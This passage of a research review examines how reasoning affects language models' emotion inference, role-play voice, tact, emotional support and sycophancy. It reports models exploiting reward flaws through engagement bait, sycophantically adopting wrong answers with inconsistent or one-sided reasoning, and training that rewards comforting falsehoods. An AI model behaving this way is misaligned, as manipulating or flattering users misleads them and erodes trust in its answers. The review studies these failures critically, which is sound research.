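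Zamani and colleagues suggest that thinking helps models infer emotions because the clues are subtle, but that it only complicates inferring beliefs because people tend to state them openly. The point about beliefs is plausible when someone has spent several paragraphs defending an opinion. But Zamani and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the models had to predict what the poster would believe after reading a counterargument, a belief the poster had not yet stated.

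The emotion questions also have a less reliable answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers after reading the poster's next message. When three people saw that message and chose among the same options, they agreed almost perfectly on beliefs but noticeably less on emotions. Thinking may have helped the Qwen models understand the poster better, or it may only have helped them predict how another language model would describe the poster.

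In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using people's own words for their feelings. They collected 33,679 Reddit posts, hid the feeling word each poster had used, and asked models to fill it in. For example, the hidden word was "afraid" in a post by someone who had landed a film role and worried that the director would discover they couldn't act.

When the researchers asked seven models to think step by step before answering, five did significantly worse. Llama-3.1-70B found the exact word 26.4% of the time when it answered directly and 19.8% when it reasoned first. GPT-4o (31.3% and 31.0%) and the smaller Llama barely changed. The three Gemma models' scores fell the most, partly because the share of their answers that followed the required format dropped from 99.9% to 76% when they reasoned first.

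These results seem to contradict those from ChangeMyView, but the two experiments differ. Shu's team used a prompt with older models that had no reasoning training. The models also had to find the author's exact word, so "grateful" counted as wrong if the author had written "thankful". That depends less on understanding a feeling than on knowing how people usually describe it. Four worked examples improved the scores of all seven models, and similar examples helped more than random ones. Choosing the word an author would use may therefore resemble the letter-string task, where models did better by picking up a pattern from examples than by reasoning about it.

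The wrong word was often a reasonable choice. Shu and colleagues showed three emotion researchers 213 posts for which GPT-4o, given examples but not using step-by-step reasoning, had chosen a clearly different emotion from the writer's. Without knowing which word was whose, a majority of the researchers preferred GPT-4o's in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. Writers presumably know better than experts how they felt, but readers can't always tell from the post alone.

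Indirect remarks are harder still. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 scenarios in which someone is sarcastic, evasive, passive-aggressive or politely critical. In one, a sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook, and the speaker tells them to go out, offers to make dinner again and adds, "don't worry about me." Seven models chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. They averaged 20.0% accuracy when they answered directly and 20.2% when prompted to work through the literal meaning, the context and the speaker's likely state of mind.

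The effect varied between models. With the reasoning prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 19.3% to 15.0%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 18.7% to 24.3%. But the scoring program couldn't read the format of 27.7% of GPT-5-mini's direct answers, and it could read all of the model's answers with the reasoning prompt. Among readable answers, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from about 26% to 24%, so its apparent gain came from better formatting.

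Chun and colleagues' answer key is too uncertain to support their conclusion that the models lack pragmatic skill and that prompting can't supply it. Three students labelled each scenario, and all three agreed on only 14% of them. On 31%, each chose a different emotion. For the remark about dinner, they chose sadness, surprise and joy, and a fourth person chose sadness as the final answer. A model that answered "anger" would have been marked wrong, though many siblings would also hear anger in the remark. With this key, the test could easily miss a moderate benefit or harm from thinking.

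### Beliefs, feelings and intentions compared

Gong and colleagues also break down their scores by type of mental state, so we can compare them with the ChangeMyView results. The table shows how thinking changed accuracy in Qwen models, in percentage points. Each row compares the same weights with thinking off and on.

| Test and model | Belief | Emotion | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench, Qwen3-8B | +17.7 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
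| ToMBench, Qwen3-32B | +2.6 | +4.8 | −0.6 |
| ToMATO, Qwen3-8B | −5.1 | −2.6 | −9.9 |
| ToMATO, Qwen3-32B | −0.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 |
| PerSo, Qwen-3.5 4B | −2.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| PerSo, Qwen-3.5 35B | −2.0 | +5.5 | −7.25 |
| PerSo, Qwen-3.5 397B | −1.5 | +7.75 | −0.5 |

Thinking helps most clearly with emotion. In every model larger than 8B, it either raised the score or left it almost unchanged. All of these tests are multiple-choice, so thinking may help by letting the model compare several descriptions of a feeling. The experiment with hidden words gives no sign that thinking also helps a model find the description unaided.

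Whether thinking helps a model work out beliefs seems to depend on where the information comes from. Scores rose on ToMBench, which uses short stories, and fell on the two tests that use conversation. ToMATO separates simple beliefs (what a speaker believes) from nested ones (what a speaker thinks the other believes). Thinking did almost no harm on simple beliefs, where Qwen3-8B scored 71.7% without it and 71.9% with it, but the same model fell from 59.5% to 49.3% on nested beliefs. The larger model lost only about one point on nested beliefs, and it gained from thinking on HiToM. Thinking may well help with nested beliefs when a model is capable enough to track them and has enough room to finish its reasoning.

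However, the belief scores may overstate how well models understand people. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that models can score up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, and that belief questions are especially easy to solve this way. Questions about intentions are harder to answer with such patterns, so they are a better test of whether a model understands people.

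Thinking lowered scores on intentions in six of the seven comparisons, by less than one point in three of them and by 4.6 to 9.9 points in the other three. On ToMATO, both Qwen models got worse even at questions with no nesting, which ask only what a speaker intends. On the related task of picking which of two replies had changed the poster's mind, thinking raised the smallest Qwen-3.5 model's score by 2.5 points and lowered the other two models' scores by two or three.

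None of these studies shows why thinking would make a model worse at judging intentions. One possibility is that it gives the model time to find an innocent explanation for a remark whose purpose is obvious. In a story that de Haan and colleagues used, a boy is cleaning a kitchen when he opens a cabinet, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts everywhere. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" With thinking on, Claude considered sarcasm, then decided that the father had only looked at the clean part of the room. With thinking off, it recognised the sarcasm. This is only one story, and Claude did slightly better with thinking on another, about a double bluff in a game of hide-and-seek.

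## Does thinking change a model's tone, register and voice?

A model can work out that a programmer is tired and still write a reply that reads like an incident report, so tone has to be tested separately. When researchers compare the same weights with more and less thinking, they mostly find small differences in both directions. Differences between reasoning models and ordinary chat models are often larger, which suggests that training shapes a model's voice more than thinking does. The evidence is limited, though, because few experiments measure tone directly and most rely on AI judges.

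### Playing a character

Role-play is a good way to test for changes in voice because a character has a recognisable way of talking. In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) gave 17 ordinary models six role-playing tests twice, once asking for direct answers and once prompting the models to reason step by step first. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four of the tests and raise them on two. They also tested seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, which generally did poorly.

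In Feng and colleagues' main example, the film pirate Jack Sparrow hears that his boat has been stolen. GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly, wrote, "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced. And I always get my ship back, savvy?" When it reasoned first, it wrote that the ship had gone off on an adventure without him and that he would "just steal her back". Feng and colleagues prefer the direct answer, which has Sparrow's catchphrases and his refusal to admit defeat. o1-mini also reasoned first, but its Sparrow still said "mate" and "savvy" and pitied anyone foolish enough to take his ship. Many readers would like that line just as much.

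Feng and colleagues give two reasons why reasoning might hurt role-play. The first, which they call attention diversion, is that a model that has to reason and play a character at the same time gives less attention to the character. The second, linguistic style drift, is that reasoning tends to be formal and structured, and this style carries over into the reply, where the character's speech should be vivid. Style drift would also explain how a trace full of headings and lists could lead an assistant to use them in its answer to the tired programmer.

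Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The researchers read 50 answers per test from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, all chosen because reasoning had lowered the score. They did not read a matching set of answers that reasoning had improved. Those answers may have been just as formal, in which case formality would not explain the failures.

### What the role-play scores measure

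Two of the four tests on which reasoning did harm consist wholly or mostly of multiple-choice questions about things like a character's motives or knowledge, so a model can fail them without writing anything in the wrong voice. Some of the changes are also so large that they may have more to do with how the scoring program parsed the answers than with role-playing. With reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 83.1% to 46.1% on English questions about what a character knows, and Llama-3.3-70B rose from 63.7% to 89.2% on questions about a character's style of behaviour.

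Two other tests score a reply by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer, so they penalise good lines that use different words. Reasoning tended to lower scores on the test that uses Harry Potter characters and raise them on the other.

CharacterEval is the test that comes closest to measuring voice. It uses a model trained on people's ratings to score replies in Chinese on 12 qualities. With reasoning, the overall score fell by an average of about 0.01 across the 17 models, most of which scored between 2 and 3. The human-likeness score fell in 12 of the 17 models, but the median change was only −0.08. These results are consistent with slight style drift.

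Four reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces scored 0.27 to 0.51 lower overall than chat models of the same family and size. Prompting those chat models to reason changed their scores by between −0.22 and +0.08. Reasoning training therefore seems to have lowered scores more than reasoning itself, although the DeepSeek models also reasoned before they answered.

Results from a later test, *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), were nearly the opposite. In group conversations with other characters, reasoning improved models' role-play, though it also led them to make more things up. OpenAI's o3 did best in English and DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, although R1 had the lowest CharacterEval score of the seven reasoning models in Feng's study.

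The scoring may explain much of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare each reply with one GPT-4.1 had written, on one of five qualities, such as use of context, general knowledge or coherence. Only one of the five penalised robotic or repetitive replies. A model could therefore score well because thinking improved what its character said, even if the character sounded a little stiffer.

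### Heroes and villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models can play villains, offers a cleaner comparison. Its 800 characters ranged from moral paragons like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains like the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon. An AI judge deducted points whenever a character's actions, words or thoughts didn't fit their traits. The researchers tested seven of the models both with and without thinking.

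Thinking made almost no difference. The average score for paragons was 3.23 with and without thinking. Thinking lowered the average by 0.05 for both good characters with flaws and selfish characters, and by 0.02 for villains. The type of character mattered far more, since models without thinking scored 0.64 lower on villains than on paragons.

The direction of the effect also varied between models. Grok 4 Fast scored higher with thinking on all four kinds of character. Qwen3-Max dropped from 2.53 to 2.18 on selfish characters, which accounts for nearly all of the average fall in that group. Yi and colleagues suggest that analysis may make models too cautious to play bad people convincingly. That could be true of some models, but the average score for villains changed by only 0.02, which is too little to need much explanation.

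These scores measure whether a character behaves as it should, and voice is only part of that. A Joffrey who was cruel in the right way but talked like a lawyer might still score well. The formula also adds a small bonus for every turn the character speaks, so a mode that produced longer dialogues would have had a slight advantage.

### Turning reasoning into speech

Work on voice assistants shows that the register of reasoning can be badly suited to conversation. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) had ordinary models solve problems step by step, then played the whole answer aloud. On school mathematics problems, answers from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 154 words and 67 unpronounceable characters, such as symbols in equations.

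The researchers tried several ways to make the answers easier to listen to. A prompt asking for speech-friendly replies cut them to 87 words but lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 87.6%. Fine-tuning the model to give short spoken answers cut them to 45 words but lowered accuracy to 68.7%. The best method let the model reason without restrictions, then had a second, smaller model rewrite the reasoning for a listener. The resulting answers were 44 words long with almost no symbols, and accuracy stayed at 92.7%.

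Listeners noticed the length of the raw reasoning more than its stiffness. On the mathematics problems, they rated the rewritten answers 4.45 out of 5 for conciseness, compared with 3.72 for the raw reasoning, but rated the two almost equally for naturalness (4.58 and 4.55). On questions about facts from Wikipedia, they rated the rewritten answers more natural, at 4.39 compared with 3.92.

In this experiment the raw reasoning was the reply, so the reply had the reasoning's register. The experiment doesn't test how much style passes from a reasoning model's trace into its separate answer. It does show that the transfer is avoidable, since the second model read all of the reasoning and still wrote plain spoken sentences, as it was trained to. *Thinking in Character* (2025) describes another approach, which is to make the reasoning fit the role.

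### Stories

Fiction depends heavily on voice. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model wrote which. In each pair, a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same company had written from the same premise. Readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 only 42.9% of the time. Neither result is statistically significant.

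In pairs where the length of GPT-5's thinking was left to the model, these readers picked its story as the more emotionally provoking 70.7% of the time. Many users had complained that GPT-5 sounded colder than GPT-4o. This result doesn't show that they were wrong about chat, because a model can sound cold in conversation and still write moving fiction.

The same study also allows a comparison within one model, because GPT-5 wrote half of its stories at high effort. At that setting it used about 11,600 reasoning tokens per story instead of 7,800, and its share of the votes was 2.9 points higher. The study was too small to detect a difference of that size. It also had no GPT-5 stories written without thinking, because developers could not switch thinking off in that version.

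By contrast, an AI judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, including 19 of the 20 that compared R1 with V3, where the students leaned towards V3. The judge's scores had earlier agreed fairly well with people's on a different set of stories. It tended to give higher scores to shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But sentence length can't explain the preference for R1, whose sentences were about as long as V3's. The judge's disagreement with the students is a good reason to distrust small gains from reasoning when only an AI has judged the writing.

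Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, report gains of this kind. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's scores on two writing tests by less than one point each, while its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 20.9 to 67.3. The researchers used Claude to label the steps in several models' reasoning traces. The models often checked and corrected their work on mathematics problems, but on writing tasks they mostly planned and seldom tested or revised a draft. Such planning could improve a story's structure without improving its sentences much.

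Thinking also has little consistent effect on variety. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), Qwen3's stories were somewhat more alike when it was thinking (89.8 compared with 83.5 on the study's scale). But the thinking version of OLMo 3.1 wrote stories that were less alike than the ordinary version's.

### Jokes

Thinking is more useful for explaining jokes than for writing them. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain cartoon captions, many of them from the *New Yorker*. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A full explanation has to mention both meanings of "weasel", the animal and the insult. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 80.4% of the points needed for full explanations without thinking and 83.6% with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Its score was lower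 with larger budgets, although most of its traces were far shorter than the limit.

*HUMORCHAIN* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning did not make models substantially better at writing funny captions for pictures. A process based on theories of humour worked better. Adding a second model, trained to recognise funny captions, to filter the results raised the share that people found funny from 45% to 67%.

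### What people prefer

The largest body of human judgements comes from Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Yi and colleagues list Arena scores for three models, each with and without thinking. The table shows these scores alongside the same-weights comparisons of writing.

| Measure and model | Less or no thinking | More thinking | Judge |
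|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.8 | AI |
| HelloBench, Qwen3-8B | 71.9 | 72.2 | AI |
| Stories preferred to GPT-4o's, GPT-5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | Seven students |
| Arena score, Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,437 | 1,447 | Public votes |
| Arena score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,438 | 1,445 | Public votes |
| Arena score, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,416 | 1,415 | Public votes |

A lead of ten points on Arena means winning about 51% of the votes in a direct comparison, so voters had almost no preference between the two modes. That rules out a large overall loss, but tone could still have got worse. Arena questions range widely and include mathematics and code, so more correct answers could make up for a colder tone.

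The main recent same-weights test of emotional intelligence, the ChangeMyView test by Zamani and colleagues, measures whether a model can identify a feeling, but not whether it can respond to one in a fitting voice. The field lacks a simple experiment in which people read replies to ordinary messages, like the programmer's, from one model with thinking on and off, and rate the tone without knowing which is which. The replies would need to be of similar length, or readers might only be judging wordiness. Replies to people in distress, where tone matters most, also raise the question of tact.

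Users' reports conflict. In the OpenAI forum thread *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, several people complained that GPT-5.3 Instant, the quick-answering model, was argumentative or sounded like a psychotherapist. One of them found GPT-5.4 Thinking better at reading intent and at creative writing. In another post, a user criticised the same model for writing Chinese fiction full of phrases no native writer would use. These are anecdotes about different models, but they show that users don't always find the thinking model colder.

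### A voice that comes from training

The best evidence that training matters comes from Bhaskar, Ye and Chen's *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). They trained small models in matched pairs, using real users' requests and a reward model that predicts which replies people would prefer. One model in each pair learned to write a chain of thought before answering, and the other learned to answer directly. The two ended up with different weights, so the study doesn't compare the same model with and without thinking, but it shows what happens when a model learns to think about conversation instead of mathematics.

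In all six main pairs, the thinking model averaged 3 to 8 points higher on chat tests. AI judges did most of the scoring, though people also favoured thinking in a smaller evaluation. On creative writing, the thinking model scored higher in five pairs. The exception was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.2 without thinking and 80.9 with it. When the researchers repeated this pair with two other reward models, thinking again lowered the score, by 1.8 points with one and 7.9 with the other. So even training aimed at conversation doesn't guarantee that thinking will help with style.

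Models that had learned to reason mainly from mathematics did much worse on the chat and writing tests. Four of them averaged between 8 and 37, while four of the thinking models trained on users' requests averaged between 42 and 54. All eight think before they answer, so thinking alone can't explain the gap. The groups also differ in other ways, such as the data they first learned from.

Bhaskar and colleagues also examined how the models exploited flaws in the reward. Those that answered directly picked up surface habits such as bullet lists, while those that thought first used subtler tricks such as engagement bait, which is writing designed to keep the user responding. A model that learns to think about its audience may therefore become less stiff and more manipulative.

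Training for a thinking mode can also change how a model writes when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) trained models to work in both modes and varied only the examples. When the thinking and non-thinking examples used different questions, the models' non-thinking answers became much shorter, while their accuracy stayed about the same. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) suggests that adding a thinking mode to Qwen3 may have made its non-thinking mode worse at questions with numerical answers.

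The table compares the same model with thinking on and off, so it misses any change that training made to both modes. Tone could therefore have changed between older chat models and newer reasoning models, even though the effects in the table are small. To measure that change, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, one with reasoning problems and one without, then have people judge the tone of each copy with thinking on and off.

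## Does thinking make a model more tactful?

Thinking can make a model more tactful, but not consistently. When a model is comforting someone, switching thinking on mostly makes little difference or helps somewhat, and training the model to think about feelings seems to help more. Thinking also makes most models less likely to agree with a user who has a fact wrong. On questions of judgement, it makes some models less likely to agree with the user and others more likely.

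Tact is hard because it requires both kindness and truthfulness, which can conflict. Suppose a user writes, "My dad died in March. He'd had chest pains for a week and I told him to rest. Could I have done more?" The reply "There was nothing you could have done" is kind but may be false, and the user probably suspects so. "Yes, a week of chest pain needs urgent attention" is true, but cruel to say to someone who is grieving.

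An assistant could instead write, "I'm so sorry. A doctor might have found something that week, and nobody can know whether it would have saved him. You told him to rest because you were looking after him, and you didn't know then what you know now." Here the assistant admits that more might have been possible but doesn't blame the user for the death.

Reasoning first could help a model find such a reply by giving it room to notice what the user is asking. Nothing can change what happened in March, so the user probably wants to know whether they are to blame, rather than to read a medical review. That question has a different answer from the one they typed. Reasoning also gives the model a chance to reject a comforting first draft that says nothing would have helped, since it can't know that.

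Reasoning could equally make the reply worse. The model might list considerations in its trace, such as the warning signs of a heart attack, hindsight bias, the stages of grief and the number of a counselling service, and then give each one a bullet point in the reply. Each item would be reasonable, but the reply would read like a briefing. The model might also decide in its trace that a grieving person needs reassurance above all, and use that to justify the falsehood.

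### Weighing truth against kindness

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how models balance the two demands. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is given the expert's rating of the cake, out of five stars, and chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

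The researchers interpreted these choices with a formula that psychologists had developed to describe polite speech in people. It gives each possible remark a value:

*U* = *w*₁ × information + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × impression

Information is high when the baker can work out the true number of stars from the remark. Kindness is high when the remark leads the baker to think the cake got many stars. Impression is high when the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. Speakers tend to choose remarks with a high total, so researchers can work backwards from the choices to the three weights. People trying to be both informative and kind may call a one-star cake "not amazing", which hints at the truth without stating it.

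The reasoning models prioritized information over kindness, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the same model in every condition. For Google and OpenAI, the researchers compared a reasoning model with a different model that didn't reason. The test also leaves out much of what tactful people do. A friend might praise a cake's icing and then mention that the middle was raw, but the models had to pick one of eight short phrases, so they could only trade kindness against information.

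In an older paper, *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) found that prompting models to reason made them more helpful but less honest. This seems to point the other way, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because helpfulness there meant giving listeners what was most useful to them, as people do when they round off the time, which is different from sparing their feelings.

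### Comforting people with thinking on and off

At least three studies have compared the same model with and without thinking on emotional support. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model play 100 people who needed support. Each had a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as getting practical advice or being listened to. The simulated user updated its mood on a scale from 0 to 100 after every reply, and its final mood became the tested model's score. Thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 54.8 to 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 53 to 65.9.

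Four people checked the simulation by reading 100 excerpts and judging whether the user's mood should have risen or fallen. They agreed with the simulated user about 85% of the time. But the score measures only how the user feels, which flattery can improve. In 11 of the 100 scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the model to agree. A reply like "There was nothing you could have done" would probably score well in these, whether or not it was true. Thinking isn't essential for a high score either, since the best model on the test, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, scored 79.9 without it.

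In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two sizes of Gemma 4. One set of simulated users had profiles listing facts such as age and occupation, and the other had longer descriptions drawn from conversations. After each message, the model labelled the user's feelings and hidden aim, and separately wrote a reply. An AI judge scored the replies for empathy.

Thinking raised the models' accuracy on the hidden aim from about 29% to 77% with the longer descriptions, and from about 31% to 45% with the factual profiles. Empathy scores changed little, by between −2.0 and +3.8 points out of 100. On this evidence, thinking helped the models understand what users wanted but didn't make their replies more comforting.

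Both halves of that result need some caution. In the ChangeMyView test by Zamani and colleagues, thinking slightly lowered accuracy on intentions. But without thinking, the Gemma models correctly labelled even openly stated aims less than 20% of the time on the longer descriptions, so they may have been failing at something more basic, such as handling a long prompt. The empathy scores depend heavily on the judge. One model's score fell by 61 points when the researchers tried a different judge on a small sample of dialogues.

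In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had twenty members of the public rank six models' replies to long posts in Chinese by people seeking help with their mental health. Two of the six were Qwen3-8B with thinking on and with thinking off. The table shows how often the raters put each one first, along with the results of the other two studies.

| Measure and model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Judge |
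|---|---|---|---|
| Final mood, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.8 | 61.3 | Simulated user |
| Final mood, Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 53 | 65.9 | Simulated user |
| Empathy, Gemma 4 31B (factual profiles) | 72.3 | 72.2 | AI |
| Empathy, Gemma 4 31B (longer descriptions) | 69.5 | 68.7 | AI |
| Empathy, Gemma 4 26B (factual profiles) | 73.5 | 71.5 | AI |
| Empathy, Gemma 4 26B (longer descriptions) | 66.7 | 70.5 | AI |
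| Ranked first, Qwen3-8B (newer posts) | 16.3% | 11.4% | 20 people |
| Ranked first, Qwen3-8B (older posts) | 10.3% | 9.5% | 20 people |

The human raters slightly preferred Qwen3-8B without thinking, although its average rank on the older posts was almost the same in both modes. The person who needed comfort did not judge the reply in any of these studies.

### Training a model to think about feelings

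Thinking may do little to help models comfort people because they mostly learn to think on math and coding problems. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort people. The model talked to simulated users like those in Zhang's test, and its reward was the user's mood at the end of the conversation. One version had to write out its thoughts about how to reply before every message, and another replied directly.

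The untrained model scored 13.3 on Zhang's test. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the direct version scored 61.7 and the thinking version 79.2, about the same as GPT-4o. With another algorithm, GRPO, the scores were 68.3 and 72.0. Training therefore raised the score more than thinking did. Training alone added about 50 points, and thinking added another 17.5 with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO.

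An AI judge rated the thinking PPO version higher for recognising deep feelings and working out what the user needed, and the direct PPO version higher for practical suggestions. For example, the thinking version might respond to the guilt behind the bereaved user's question, while the direct version might suggest a support group. Wang and colleagues also noticed that models trained without thinking tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

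Thinking made a much bigger difference when the training was harder. Wang and colleagues repeated the PPO training with a simulated user that revealed less about its feelings and responded well to fewer of the model's approaches. The thinking version still reached 66.4 on the original test, but the direct version reached only 19.8. They suggest that this user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

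Part of the gap between the versions may come from their instructions. The researchers told the thinking version to consider emotionally intelligent strategies, and told the direct version that natural replies are brief, casual and full of everyday expressions. A brief reply leaves less room to show insight. The same simulated user trained and graded the models, so they may have learned to please that user. The PPO thinking version's lead shrank from 17.5 points to 8.7 in simulated everyday chat, which was not the focus of the training.

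The reward also did not depend on whether the model's replies were true. If telling the bereaved user that nothing could have helped improves their mood, this training encourages the model to say it, even if it is false. Training for warmth can also make models less accurate.

Yao and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to think about feelings in four steps. It identifies the person's emotions and situation, looks for the causes and beliefs behind them, works out what the person wants from a reply, and then chooses a strategy. The team fine-tuned it on 200 examples that a psychology professional had reviewed, then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that followed the format and suited the post. The raters ranked its replies first for 44.3% of the newer posts and 37.5% of the older ones, far more often than those of ordinary Qwen3-8B in either mode.

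It is unclear how much the four steps contributed. Yao and colleagues also trained a version without them and compared the two on automatic measures, such as how closely the wording matched human replies. The four-step version did slightly better on most of these. But the human raters didn't rank the version without the steps, so their preference could come mainly from the training.

Prompting experiments can separate the two because they don't change the model's weights. In *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (2025), models organised their reasoning around concepts such as the user's emotion and a strategy for responding. For Llama 3 and GPT-4, human raters scored the emotional support in these replies higher than in direct replies or those that followed ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The prompts based on Grice's theory had a similar effect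 on how well models understood implied meaning, so telling a model what to think about seems to work better than just telling it to think.

Users may also find a model kinder because they can see it thinking. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot displayed its supposed thoughts for five seconds before giving advice, and the researchers generated the advice the same way for everyone. People who saw it thinking about their feelings rated it more empathetic than did people who saw no thoughts. Studies in which raters can see the trace may therefore overstate how much thinking improves the reply.

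### Disagreeing with the user

Tact also requires honesty, so a model that agrees too readily isn't being tactful. A model is sycophantic when it gives up its own answer or judgement to agree with or please the user. This may feel pleasant at the time, but it doesn't help someone who wanted an honest opinion.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested whether reasoning reduces sycophancy. They gave six models about 6,000 multiple-choice questions. Roughly half had a right answer, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. The rest asked for a judgement, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project.

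The researchers recorded each model's answer, then asked again while suggesting a different one. In some versions the user wrote "I think the answer is", followed by the suggestion, and in others a Stanford professor suggested it. When a question had a right answer, the suggestion was always wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that matched the suggestion. Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt to think step by step.

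The table's first two columns of results cover factual questions the model had originally answered correctly. The last column covers questions of judgement on which the user gave an opinion. It shows how many times reasoning stopped the model from agreeing with them and how many times it made the model agree.

| Model | Gave in to user (direct → reasoning) | Gave in to professor (direct → reasoning) | Reasoning stopped / caused agreement |
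|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% | 624 / 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% | 315 / 278 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% | 71 / 194 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% | 225 / 598 |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% | 463 / 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% | 7 / 615 |

On the factual questions, reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, often by a lot. This counts against the idea that thinking makes models generally worse with people, since giving in to someone who is wrong is a social failing as well as a factual one. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave in to users about twice as often when it reasoned first. It had little room to improve because it seldom gave in without reasoning, but the same was true of o3-mini, which did improve.

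The protection was less reliable on questions of judgement, which are closer to the situations where people need tact. When the user gave an opinion, reasoning caused more agreement than it prevented in three of the six models. When the opinion came from a professor, this happened only in Claude, and by a small margin. Feng and colleagues count all of this agreement as sycophancy, but since these questions have no right answer, some of it may be reasonable openness to another view.

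A model can also have a lower sycophancy rate without keeping its right answer. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a third option, neither its original answer nor the suggested one, in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% without reasoning. All six models are now old, and most are ordinary chat models that reasoned only when prompted to. o3-mini reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, so its conditions with and without a reasoning prompt differ less than the other models' do.

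### Good arguments for the wrong answer

When a model reasoned and still gave in, it often produced a poor argument for the user's view. Feng and colleagues examined these cases in the three open models. Three doctoral students read 200 traces and described what had gone wrong, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest into the resulting categories. On factual questions, the most common fault was inconsistency, where the trace supported a different answer, or none, but the conclusion switched to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer.

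On questions of judgement, the usual fault was one-sidedness. In one question, a novelist feels guilty because he enjoys writing torture scenes that are crucial to his book, and the user thinks he should stop. Qwen2.5-7B raised concerns about ethics, mental health, creative integrity, the effect on readers and professional responsibility, and agreed with the user. It never seriously discussed the possibility that a horror writer might enjoy his work without being a danger to anyone.

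Feng and colleagues have only weak evidence for calling such reasoning deceptive. The suggested answer to a factual question was always wrong, so any trace that ended there had to contain a mistake or an unsupported step. To show that a tendency to agree caused these faults, they would need to compare these traces with those from the models' ordinary wrong answers. One-sided arguments need a similar check, because a model might argue just as one-sidedly when it disagrees with the user.

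Another part of the study suggests that reasoning sometimes changed a model's answer, rather than just making excuses for one it had already reached. The researchers divided each trace into ten parts and used the model's internal activations to estimate which answer it favoured at each point. When reasoning had caused the sycophancy, the model favoured its own answer at first and moved towards the user's as the trace went on.

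When reasoning stopped a model from giving in, the model usually ignored the suggestion in its trace. Models were more likely to openly reject the professor's suggestion than the user's. Ignoring the suggestion is enough to pass this test, but in conversation it can be tactless, because people generally want some response to what they said.

Agreeing isn't always kind, either. Suppose the bereaved user adds, "I think it was my fault." A sycophantic model would agree, which would be cruel and probably unfair. Thinking may make that reply less likely, but a model that thinks and still agrees could also list reasons why the user is to blame.

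## Does thinking make a model less cooperative?

Thinking made several models from 2024 and 2025 much less cooperative in games played for points. It made almost no difference in two somewhat later models, and the reasoning models tested in 2026 cooperated about as often as older chat models. These games test something new because a model has to give up points to cooperate, so it can work out exactly what a partner hopes for and still keep its points.

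### The public goods game

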